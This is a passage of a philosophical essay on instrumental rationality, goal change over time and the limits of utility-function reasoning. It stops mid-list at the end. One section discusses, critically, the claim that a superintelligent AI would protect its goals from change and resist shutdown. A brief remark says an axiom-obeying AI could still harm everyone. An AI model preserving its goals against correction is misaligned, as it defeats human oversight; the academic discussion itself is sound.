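The wide reading helps the ruler only if he can give up his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires killing his rival. If he can do neither, he can satisfy the requirement only by intending to kill his rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* combines this with the plausible principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to take any necessary means to it. It follows that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival, which is the conclusion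 the wide reading was meant to avoid.

One reply is to reject the principle about necessary means, which is also doubtful in less violent examples. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which requires first accepting the invitation. But he knows that if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. It is far from obvious that he ought to accept, even though accepting is necessary.

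Another objection to the wide reading is that it treats the three ways of becoming coherent alike. The walker could go out again or drop the target, but she could also persuade herself that she will reach 30,000 steps without going out again. That would mean dropping a well-founded belief because it is inconvenient, which seems less rational than the other two options. So a person who satisfies the wide requirement may still have changed the wrong attitude.

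### Why coherence should matter

If the walker's target is harming her, it is hard to see what is good about making her intentions fit it. In 2005, the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked more generally what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. If coherent people usually fare better, that might be a reason to have the habit of coherence, but it does not follow that there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Kolodny also doubts that the habit makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, since a person can become coherent by changing a good attitude as easily as a bad one.

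Kolodny argues that these requirements only seem to have authority. When we call the walker irrational, we point to something she already believes she has reason to do. If she thinks she has good reason to reach 30,000 steps, the criticism feels compelling because of that belief, which may be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this explanation with a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the intention. She then forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for her plan. This goes against her own judgment about what she has reason to do, but it makes her attitudes more coherent in one respect. Her judgment can't explain that improvement, and most of us would prefer that she hadn't formed the second intention, even though her attitudes would have been less coherent without it.

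Others have tried to say what is good about coherence itself. Jonathan Way suggests that it avoids waste, since someone who intends an end but not the means keeps checking her progress and looking for opportunities to no purpose. Michael Bratman thinks that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that a person whose intentions do not fit together is failing to do so.

Christine Korsgaard argues that someone choosing among her desires has to regard some way of choosing as expressing herself, and in doing so acts as one agent. Korsgaard calls this unity a practical necessity imposed by deliberation, whatever the metaphysical facts about persons. A related Kantian argument for instrumental norms is that someone who constantly failed to connect her means with her ends would hardly be an agent. The usual objection is that a single lapse doesn't threaten her status as an agent, so the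 argument gives her no reason to be coherent every time.

None of these defences favours keeping a bad goal over dropping it. The walker wastes no effort once she has abandoned the target, and she governs herself at least as well by abandoning it as by limping round the block. On Bratman's account, if the ruler really can't revise his end, he isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so self-government gives him no reason to be coherent there. But John Brunero objected that the ruler may not know he can't revise it. He might reflect carefully, decide to stay in power and then choose the means, which looks very much like self-government. Someone who has never tried to give up a goal similarly has no way of knowing whether she could.

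### Whether dropping a goal is itself a failure

On the wide reading, a person can become coherent by giving up her goal. But keeping a goal is usually one of the best means of achieving it, so giving it up might itself look like a failure to take the necessary means.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require keeping to a mistaken goal. They were responding to the claim that a superintelligent AI would tend to protect its goals from change because it would then be better at achieving them. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which they call means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. The claim about AI relies on means-rationality alone. They argue that dropping a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal she has.

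One of their examples is about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night, before she has turned down any cake, and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday, so she never declines cake while she has the goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* among challenges to the view that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, but does not assess its argument. Readers who discussed the paper on LessWrong were mostly unconvinced. One adapted another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She knows this but does not press the button. The critic argued that she makes her mistake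 on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but declines to do something necessary to get one.

Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will later lack the means to your goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic replied that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means, even if the person no longer has the goal by then.

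The critic seems to be right about Marian and wrong about Ronya. Marian spends the first day painting a wall that she still intends to finish but knows she won't, which is incoherent even on the wide reading. Ronya drops her goal at once, so she never has an intention that conflicts with what she expects to do. A person can therefore give up a goal without being incoherent, but while she has it, she can't coherently refuse to do what she believes is necessary to achieve it.

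Decision theory gives a less permissive answer than the wide reading. An agent who maximises expected utility uses her current utility function to evaluate every option, including changing her goals. If she now cares only about how many blue walls there will ever be, losing interest in blue walls will usually have low expected utility. Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards choices that preserve an agent's basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random. In the LessWrong discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it. He claims only that instrumental rationality does not prohibit dropping it.

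An agent may also have more than one goal. Thorstad points out that staying in existence may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with others, so we cannot infer that it serves the agent's goals as a whole. The same applies to keeping a goal. Keeping the target of 30,000 steps helps the walker reach it, but makes it harder for her to get enough sleep or let her shin heal. If those matter more to her, then even under expected utility theory she should drop the target.

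The argument about timing also depends on the assumption that a person who isn't irrational at any moment isn't irrational at all. Andreou (2023) discusses a conflicting view, defended by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. For example, a man might take up the cello, Russian and carpentry in turn and drop each after a month. He may always take the means to the goal he has at the time, but after ten years he can't play the cello, speak Russian or build a chair. If he wanted throughout to become good at something, he has pursued that goal badly. If he had no lasting goal, it is less clear that he was irrational, though he may well have missed out.

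Southan adds that, for people at least, dropping a goal may be a mistake about their own well-being if keeping it would have made their lives go better, even if they did nothing instrumentally irrational. Someone who can rationally drop a goal therefore still has to work out when to do so. The walker with the sore shin can rationally quit, and so can a medical student who wants to quit a week before her final examination. HungryTurtle's violinist can too, but she still has to find out whether the conservatory would be good for her.

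### Committing now or waiting

The decision is harder when someone has to commit before she knows whether her goal will last. Suppose a woman of twenty-five inherits money and wants to restore a derelict theatre. If she signs a binding contract now, the money will pay for a full restoration, worth 100 by her present goal. If she waits ten years, she can spend the money on whatever she then cares about most, but prices will have risen, so what she buys will be worth only 80 by the goal she has then. Let p be the probability that she will still want to restore the theatre. Assume that if she doesn't, the theatre will be worth nothing by her new goal, and spending on the new goal would be worth nothing by her present one.

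| Choice | What happens to her goal | Value by her present goal | Value by the goal she has later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | It lasts | 100 | 100 |
| Commit now | It changes | 100 | 0 |
| Wait | It lasts | 80 | 80 |
| Wait | It changes | 0 | 80 |

If she judges the result by the goal she will have later, committing is worth 100p on average and waiting is worth 80. She should wait if p is below 0.8, so a 25% chance of changing her mind is enough to make the contract a bad idea.

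If only her present goal counts, waiting is worth 80p, because she values the money only if she eventually spends it on the theatre. Committing is worth 100, because the contract will restore the theatre whatever she comes to want. She therefore has more reason to sign now if she is more likely to change her mind later. If we assume instead that the restoration fails if she loses interest, committing is worth only 100p, which is still more than waiting is worth whenever p is above zero.

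So the possibility of a change of heart does not by itself support caution. It supports caution only if she gives weight to what she will want later, and she may need to give it a lot. Let w be the weight she gives to her later goal when it differs from her present one, with 1 − w left for the present goal. Then:

Committing = 100p + 100(1 − p)(1 − w)

Waiting = 80p + 80(1 − p)w

Waiting is better when w exceeds (100 − 80p) / (180(1 − p)). This means w must exceed two-thirds if there is an even chance that her goal will change, and five-ninths even if the change is certain. With equal weights she should always commit, because waiting only helps one goal at the expense of the other and loses a fifth of the value.

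This affects HungryTurtle's argument for holding back. The student who practises less because she might leave music is judging her practice by what it will be worth to her later self. A student who cared only about her present ambition might practise harder, or sign something that made it hard to quit. The calculation also assumes we can measure both goals on one scale, a substantial assumption when one is a theatre and the other is, say, a large family.

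### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes someone who commits himself for this reason. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of the man who asks her as only a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document.

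Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception for a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, because addiction clouds his judgment when he begs for one. The nobleman, by contrast, may be thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still plausibly feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and thinks her husband has, in a sense, replaced him.

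In the terms of the theatre example, the young man gives his later goal no weight. He might be right to do so, but we can't tell from the story, because most readers will share his view that the peasants should have the land. If a young reactionary instead made his wife promise to evict the peasants even if he later became kinder, few people would want her to keep her word. Both young men are equally sincere and equally afraid of losing their ideals, so our sympathies depend on which ideals we think are better.

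Parfit thinks a person deciding what to do can't avoid judging whether their values are justified. He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. On one theory of self-interest, the young man should give his future values the same weight as his present ones, so he should avoid signing petitions that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit objects that this treats his ideals as mere preferences. If the young man believes that his future values are worthless, he can't consistently give them as much weight as the values he believes are justified.

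The values people hold later in life are not necessarily better than their earlier ones. People often learn from experience, but they can also lose good ideals, and Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems as they age. He adds that if someone predicts a particular change of mind and believes it will make her wiser, she has in effect already changed her mind. That is true, but she may instead expect to be wiser at forty without knowing what she will conclude. In that case she has no new view to adopt now and can only leave herself free to act on her conclusions later.

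People sometimes change goals without judging that the old goal was mistaken. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost interest. He did lose interest, but not because he decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. Most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems once he no longer wanted to. Parfit uses this to challenge anyone who thinks that a rational person must give future desires equal weight. If a desire he used to have gives him no reason to act now, it is not obvious why a desire he doesn't yet have should give him one.

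### Corrections and mere changes

Richard Pettigrew spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that his values might change if he did. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Her later goals then count in the decision along with her present ones.

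The right choice can depend on how much weight a person gives to her past, present and future selves. Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her better now, but she has read that people who train for the police come to value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and would be worth 18 to the self she would become by doing it, while conservation work is worth 6 to all of them. She should join the police if that future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. If all three selves count equally, police work averages about 7.3, compared with 6 for conservation work.

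Pettigrew warns that giving equal weight to all of a person's selves can favour adapting her values to the world over changing the world. Someone in an oppressive society might have to choose between fighting the oppression and learning to approve of it. If she would become enthusiastic enough about it, equal weights would favour learning to approve. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the person's present values.

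Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities when he retires. Fernando wants to accept, but accepting is irreversible, and he knows that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should accept, because his later values are some distance from his present ones and so get less weight. The more strongly the older Fernando will object, the further away his values are and the less they count, so a future self can't decide the matter just by having extreme preferences.

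But weighting by closeness has a serious drawback for someone whose present goal is badly mistaken. The later self who has seen the mistake will have very different values, so she will get little weight. The more misguided a person is now, the less she would listen to her wiser later self. To judge which values are better, we need to know what will cause the change, not just how far apart the values are.

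Pettigrew examines this question while discussing a view he does not accept, that a person's values are opinions about what is objectively valuable. On this view, it makes sense for a person to defer to her later opinion if it will be better informed and she will reach it rationally, but not just because it comes later. Someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be sure she is floating in outer space, but that is no reason to believe it now.

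Pettigrew's example of someone who expects to learn is Effie, who is deciding whether to join the army. At twenty she thinks a military career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so its expected value is 5, the same as civilian life. By thirty she will be 90% confident in one of those two values, so she will value the career at either 8.2 or 1.8. Pettigrew has her choose at twenty. If she could instead choose at thirty, without losing anything by waiting, she would enlist if she valued the career at 8.2 and otherwise remain a civilian at 5. On average the delayed choice is worth 6.6, compared with 5 for choosing at twenty.

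Effie should wait even if only her present values count, because she wants to do what is worthwhile and expects to know more about it later. The reason for caution in the theatre example was different, because it required the woman to care about satisfying her later goal for its own sake. Someone who expects to change but not to learn anything doesn't have Effie's reason to wait.

Fernando's partner, Franklin, is in that position. He prefers health charities to educational ones, but from watching his family he expects to prefer educational ones by the time he retires. He thinks both preferences are reasonable and doesn't expect to discover anything between now and then, so his later preference won't correct his present one. He might still defer to it out of consideration for his future self, much as he might let a friend choose the restaurant.

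A person can ask what her later self is likely to know and whether anything will distort that self's judgment. The Russian nobleman has good reason to distrust his later self, who will gain by keeping the land. But he might also learn something that bears on his original aim, for example that the terms of his document would lead the peasants to lose the land to moneylenders within a year. A better promise would let his wife release him if he brought her news of that kind, but hold him to his word if he had only grown fond of the estate.

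The man who opened a restaurant may have changed in both ways. After a few years he knows how it feels to miss every evening at home, which he could only guess at when he was saving up. If that knowledge changed his mind, he has corrected a mistake. If he already understood the hours at twenty-five and now likes different things, his younger self wasn't mistaken about what he wanted, though he might have been more considerate of his older self, who would have to work the evenings.

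## The reply that utility already includes everything you value

Suppose the man who opened a restaurant had valued his evenings at home all along, and simply didn't think about them while he was saving up. A decision theorist can deal with his case quickly, and several commenters dealt with HungryTurtle's violinist in much the same way:

1. A person's utility function reflects everything he values, including evenings at home.
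2. By that function, running the restaurant was worth less than something else he could have done.
3. So he was not maximising his utility when he opened it. He was maximising an estimate of his utility that left out the evenings.
4. Instrumental rationality requires him to maximise his utility, so his disappointment counts against his estimate and not against rationality.

The reply applies to every earlier example in which someone does badly by her own values. For example, the agent who gave up all the beauty in her world for happiness would have done better by maximising true utility. The reply is also awkward for critics, because to show that the agent harmed herself, they have to measure her results by her true utility, which is what she would be maximising if she followed the reply.

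### What the representation theorems prove

It would be easy to dismiss the reply if utility functions were an economist's fiction. But in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe a person as maximising expected utility if her preferences between gambles obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
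- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

We can construct the utility function from her preferences:

1. Give her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0.
2. For any outcome in between, find the chance of the best outcome (with the worst as the alternative) that she would accept as an even swap for it. Continuity guarantees that there is one. That chance is the outcome's utility.
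3. Take any more complicated gamble and replace each of its outcomes with the matching gamble between best and worst. By independence, she likes the new gamble exactly as much.
4. The new gamble can end only in the best or the worst outcome, and its chance of ending in the best is the expected utility of the original gamble. She prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance.

The walker with the umbrella originally valued a dry walk carrying it at 6, a dry walk without it at 10, and a soaking at 0, so she needed at least a 60% chance of staying dry to leave it at home. The forecast gave her a 70% chance, so she left it. Once her pneumonia lowers the value of a soaking to −10, she needs an 80% chance, so with the same forecast she takes the umbrella.

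Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived them too, using seven axioms about preferences between acts. For example, if someone prefers a ticket that pays £100 for rain over one that pays £100 for dry weather, we can infer that she thinks rain is more likely.

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. For example, a tenant in Leeds might prefer York to Leeds, Hull to York and Leeds to Hull, and be willing to pay £100 for each move to a place she prefers. After three moves she is back in Leeds and £300 poorer.

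These theorems show that a person can have a utility function without ever having thought about one, which supports the reply. But they support it less than they seem to, because the function represents the preferences a person has, and those may not reflect everything she values. The walker's preferences obey the axioms both before and after she remembers her illness, so she has a utility function each time, but the first one doesn't take her illness into account.

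As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the theorem also implies that we cannot represent someone as maximising expected utility if her preferences violate any of the four axioms. Many people's preferences probably violate completeness. A violinist may be unable to rank a life of concerts against a life with a large family, yet not be indifferent between them. If so, she has no utility function in this sense, and it makes no sense to tell her that she failed to maximise it.

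*Rational preference* (1996) concludes more generally that "maximise your expected utility" is misleading advice, because someone who obeys the axioms is already following it and someone who doesn't has no utility function to maximise. The useful advice is to attend to the axioms.

### A utility function for any behaviour

We can describe any behaviour as maximising utility if we choose the utility function afterwards. For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what someone did and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a function that equals 1 whenever the creature moves as it actually does.

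Even under uncertainty, we can construct a utility function that makes any choice optimal. If the walker forgets her pneumonia and leaves the umbrella at home, we can assign a utility of 1 to every outcome in which she leaves it and 0 to every outcome in which she takes it. Leaving it then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, while taking it has 0. Her choice maximizes this function even if she ends up in hospital.

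So if anything can count as an outcome, nobody can fail to maximise utility. That makes the reply impossible to refute, but it also makes step 3 false, because the restaurant owner was maximising a utility function after all. He also could not have used this function to decide, since we can write it down only once we know what he did.

The axioms lose their force in the same way. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences violate transitivity unless we treat "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes, which removes the cycle. The tenant could likewise explain that she enjoys moving house. AI Impacts jokes about an airline that boasts of pumping money out of a passenger. Someone who flies from London to Rome, then to Paris and back to London, pays three fares to end up where she started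 because she wants the trip.

We can't solve this by banning fine distinctions between outcomes, because some of them matter, as the passenger's does when she cares where she has been. The philosopher John Broome proposed that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another if they differ only in certain ways, such as in which option the person turned down. With that rule, transitivity again rules out some preferences. But applying the rule requires deciding which differences are worth caring about, and a Humean who thinks that reason can't criticise ends will not want to decide that.

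A simpler answer is that a utility function should describe preferences the person actually has. The walker didn't value leaving her umbrella at home for its own sake, so a function that rewards her for leaving it doesn't describe her preferences. This seems right, but her choice alone doesn't show it. We also need to know how she feels about the soaking, or what she would say if we reminded her of her lungs.

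### Three things "utility" can mean

Some economists tried to do without that kind of evidence. In the theory of revealed preference, a person who chooses x when she could have had y counts as preferring x, and her utility function is any set of numbers that ranks x above y. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called this an "enchanted world of definitions", in which an egoist, an altruist and a militant who fights for his class all maximise their own utility if their choices are consistent.

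A person fails to fit the definition only if her choices are inconsistent, for instance if she chooses x over y and then promptly chooses y over x. Sen thought even inconsistency was hard to test for. People like variety, so someone who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday need not be inconsistent, and over a longer period her tastes may have changed. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

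Sen objected that the definition leaves out everything we can learn about people's preferences and welfare from sources other than their choices. He also objected to inferring too much from choices, which may be a compromise between a person's welfare and other considerations. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complained that economists use one ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual choices. He wrote that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

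The problem with the reply is that it uses the word "utility" for several different things, including what a person chooses, what she would choose on reflection, and what is best for her welfare. Suppose a violinist practises every weekend. If she thought about it honestly for an hour, she would keep her Sundays free for her friends. Stopping for a year would be best for her welfare, because she is injuring her wrist, but even on reflection she would accept the injury for the sake of the music.

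| What "utility" ranks | Does she fail to maximise it? | Can she use it to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | No | No, because it only records her decision |
| What she would prefer on reflection | Yes, by practising on Sundays | Yes, as far as her reflection goes |
| What is good for her | Yes, by playing at all | Only if she can find out what is good for her |

The reply sounds true by definition if utility is a ranking based on what she chooses, because a consistent person can't then fail to maximise it. But step 3 requires that she fail to maximise it.

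If utility ranks what is good for her, a failure is possible, but step 4 becomes doubtful. Parfit's nobleman would be better off keeping his estates, but few people would call him irrational for giving them to the peasants. This kind of utility is also hard to use. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, reports his view that if utility measures how good outcomes objectively are, we can use it to assess choices but not to guide them.

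The reply works best if utility ranks what she would prefer on reflection. She can fail by this standard, and she can reduce that risk by reflecting before she commits. But an hour's reflection may miss some of what she values. The reply is certain only if we define reflection so that it never misses anything. Step 1 is then true by definition, but nobody can reflect that way.

### Building values into the consequences

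Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Critics offer counterexamples, such as a judge who convicts an innocent man to prevent a riot. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes how consequentialists can respond by counting the violation of the man's rights as part of the outcome, and treating it as bad enough that convicting him no longer has the best outcome. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" a moral theory.

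The method works because an outcome can include more than what an act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be true if the person performed the act. If Abe breaks a promise, the outcome includes the fact that he broke it.

Most people think that Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, even though two broken promises are presumably worse than one. To get this result, consequentialists usually give each person a separate ranking of outcomes, so that Abe's ranking can treat his own broken promise as worse than the other two. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions an extreme case, in which a theory that forbids all lying is restated so that each person treats her own lies as infinitely bad.

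If philosophers could restate every moral theory this way, then consequentialism would have no content, since an act's having the best outcome would mean only that the act was right. Brown argues that they can't. He defines consequentialism as the view that right acts are those that maximise a single complete ranking of possible worlds, and proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

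- It permits the same outcomes whoever is choosing.
- It always permits at least one of the available acts.
- If it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it never permits y while x is available.

One theory that fails the third condition permits any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 isn't. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, so 80 and 100 are both permissible. No fixed ranking can produce both results, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to tie.

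"Maximise your utility" has some content for the same reason, as long as we don't redefine the outcomes for each choice. Someone who follows one fixed ranking can't change her preference between 80 and 100 just because a third option has changed. But being consistent doesn't prevent her from having a mistaken goal. A violinist who ranks every possible life by its musical success also follows a fixed ranking, and she can neglect her friends without being inconsistent.

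A ranking of outcomes can depend on values that have to be identified first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy consequentializes the theory that people ought to obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it, turning it into a theory that ranks outcomes by whether the person breaks a commandment. Whoever constructs that ranking has to look up the commandments first. Similarly, we can add friendship to the violinist's utility function only after we learn from some other source that she values it.

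### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth lets true utility include fairness, justice and anything else people care about. He welcomes a model that people with very different moral views can use, since he isn't defending consequentialism. But in decision theory, people are supposed to maximise a utility function, and neither of the kinds available to them seems suitable to him.

A broad utility function depends on many features of the world, so it could plausibly capture what a person values, but it is usually too complicated to write down and use. A narrow one depends on only a few features, such as money, so a person can write it down and use it, but maximising it thoroughly tends to lead to proxy failure. The reply is about broad functions, but anyone who calculates utility will be using a narrow one.

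Neth compares this to a problem about induction. Rudolf Carnap had developed a formal logic for drawing conclusions from evidence, and in 1946 Nelson Goodman objected that the results depend on which basic terms we use. For example, "grue" could mean green if someone examines the object before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds examined later will be blue. Carnap agreed that people would need a further theory to apply his logic. Neth thinks decision theory has a similar gap, because somebody must discover the correct utility function before its mathematics can be used.

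The violinist may not need to write anything down. If she compares options directly and keeps her preferences in line with the axioms, the representation theorems guarantee that she will maximise some utility function. Neth replies that this gives her very little guidance, because the function could be almost anything, and an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone.

Someone who maximises a proxy also obeys the axioms. The agent who maximises happiness has complete and transitive preferences at every step until no beauty is left, and she could extend them to gambles by maximising expected happiness. None of the axioms requires her to stop. Neth adds that having an AI system learn a person's preferences instead of her utility function would not help, since under the theorems' assumptions learning one amounts to learning the other.

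Comparing options directly does have one advantage that Neth doesn't discuss, which is that people can respond to things they couldn't have listed. A family may give two houses the same score and still find on a second visit that everyone prefers one of them. They can choose it without knowing why. But they have to visit the house, or at least imagine it in some detail, and the violinist can only imagine her life at forty.

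The dilemma is also less severe for small decisions. To choose between two restaurants for dinner, a person needs to consider only what differs between them, perhaps the food, the price and the walk home. Leaving out nearly everything else she values does no harm, because neither dinner affects it. The dilemma becomes serious when a decision affects most of her life, or when she searches so widely that she finds options affecting things she never thought to include.

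### A standard of success and a method of deciding

The best defence of the reply is that it describes what counts as a good decision, not how to make one. Thoma distinguishes these two uses of expected utility theory. A person can choose rationally by its standard without calculating anything, and the standard could be correct even if most people would do better by following simple rules of thumb. Brown makes the same distinction about consequentialism, and gives falling asleep as an example of something people do less well when they aim at it. Someone who wants to maximise her utility may therefore have good reason not to try to calculate it.

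This defence deals with the complaint that nobody can write down a broad utility function. Nobody can write down everything that makes a novel good either, but some novels are better than others, and an author can tell when cutting a chapter has improved the book.

The standard also tells a person to include a value in her description of the outcomes once she has noticed it. Thoma considers living on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't. If both are equally likely, going is worth 110 on average, and staying at home is worth 100, so she should go. But this description leaves out a good deal, including whether she will have enough money. Thoma cites a rule from the philosopher James Joyce: if a person would prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, she hasn't yet described the outcome fully.

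Suppose Thoma's sailor realises that she would miss her friends. The rule requires her to split "life on a boat" into two outcomes, one in which they visit and one in which they don't. If their absence would lower the year's value by 30, and she thinks they are as likely to visit as not, the average value falls by 15, to 95, so she should stay at home. The rule is more precise than the advice to "consider your friends", because it lets her work out that she should still go if the chance of a visit is above two-thirds.

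She can apply this rule only to circumstances she has thought of, and whether she can allow for the others is a separate problem. But she doesn't have to describe every outcome completely. Savage called a problem that includes everything relevant a "grand world" problem, and the simplified ones that people solve "small world" problems. Joyce holds that relying on a small-world problem is rational to the extent that a person has good reason to believe the grand-world problem would have the same solution. Thoma suggests being more lenient, since accepting a slightly worse decision may be sensible if it avoids the effort of finding the best one.

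Joyce's test also helps us judge whether the reply shows that rationality isn't at fault. Decision theorists usually excuse ignorance of facts, so the drinker who poured petrol into her gin and tonic acted rationally if she had every reason to think it was gin. If we excuse an overlooked value in the same way, the violinist can be entirely rational, pursue her goal well, and end up worse off than if she had pursued it badly, which is what HungryTurtle was worried about. If we don't excuse it, we have to call her irrational for missing something she may have had no way to notice.

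By Joyce's test, whether a violinist's reasoning is at fault depends on what she had reason to suspect. A violinist of twenty who hasn't seen a friend for a year, and feels uneasy when anyone mentions it, has good reason to think her plans leave out something that could change them. If she carries on without asking, her reasoning is at fault, as the commenters claimed. A child of ten who has done little but practise since she was four may have no such reason. She can make the best use of everything she knows about her values and still be heading for a life she will not like.

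## Averaging over several candidate goals

A twenty-year-old violinist who suspects that her plans leave something out can act without first working out exactly what she values. She can list the goals that might be right, give each a probability, and choose the act that does best on the weighted average. This is the rule of maximising expected utility, applied to uncertainty about goals rather than facts. It gives her a way to act on the reply that utility already includes everything, because she needs only a list of candidate goals and their probabilities, not her complete utility function.

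### The left-or-right robot

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends this procedure with the example of a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. The correct goal gives one point per turn either for being on the left-hand square or for being on the right-hand square, and the robot cannot find out which. It gives "left" a probability of 50.1% and "right" 49.9%. To maximise the average, it goes left and stays there for ever. This looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the robot ignore the right-hand square.

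Armstrong judges the policy from the position of someone who doesn't yet know which goal will get the higher probability. For example, a woman who cares only about the right-hand square might think it has an even chance of being the robot's favourite. If the robot commits to its favourite, she gets every turn or none, which is half the turns on average. If it moves back and forth to be fair, it wastes turns on the centre square. Without any pauses, it would spend only a quarter of its turns on the right. Longer stops would bring her share closer to half but never up to it. So she should want the robot to commit, and so should someone who cares only about the left. She will be sorry if the right-hand square's probability turns out to be 49.9%, but by her own standards the policy was the best one before she knew that.

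Armstrong notes that the robot would do just as well by this test if it followed the less likely goal or tossed a coin. The test therefore supports committing to one goal, and the only reason to choose the more likely one is its higher average. If we still feel that the robot has gone wrong, Armstrong thinks it is because we know something about real goals that the example leaves out.

### Dividing a hundred hours

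Diminishing returns are much of what a simple average over candidate goals leaves out. Suppose the violinist has 100 free hours a month. She thinks there is a 0.51 probability that music is what matters to her and a 0.49 probability that her friends are. If value grows in proportion to time, spending x hours on music and the rest with friends is worth 0.51x + 0.49(100 − x) on average, or 49 + 0.02x. She should therefore give all 100 hours to music, even though she gets nothing if her friends are what matters.

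If value instead grows with the square root of the time spent, she maximises 0.51√x + 0.49√(100 − x), where x is the number of hours she gives to music. The best ratio of music to friends is (0.51/0.49)², or about 52 hours for music and 48 for her friends. The probabilities are the same as before, but the first few hours of each are now worth so much that she should not give up either.

A third goal that she hasn't listed, such as keeping a garden, gets no time under either assumption. Listing it may not help much. If she gives the garden a probability of 0.02 and takes 0.01 from each of the others, her best division depends on how fast returns diminish:

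| How value grows with hours | Music (0.50) | Friends (0.48) | Garden (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| With the square root | 52.0 | 47.9 | 0.1 |
| With the logarithm | 50 | 48 | 2 |

If a goal's value grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, the garden gets about five minutes a month. If the value grows with the logarithm of the hours, each goal gets a share of the time exactly equal to its probability, because a goal's value falls without limit as its hours approach zero.

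In Armstrong's milder version, the reward for a turn on a square falls as the robot spends more turns there. After n turns, the next one earns 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.18 after a hundred turns and 0.07 after a million. As long as both goals have some probability and the robot counts later turns for slightly less than earlier ones, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares for ever. Armstrong thinks we fear single-minded optimisers partly because we know that our own values also have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than a world with both.

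But an agent has to use the right rate of diminishing returns in the calculation. In the discussion of *When Goodharting is optimal*, a reader pointed out that this rate may be hard to infer, and that if the agent averages over several possible rates, the candidate goals whose value levels off most slowly will probably dominate. Armstrong suggested rescaling them in response.

### Armstrong's conditions

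Armstrong concludes that we need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The agent maximises the average of the candidates, and not only the likeliest one.
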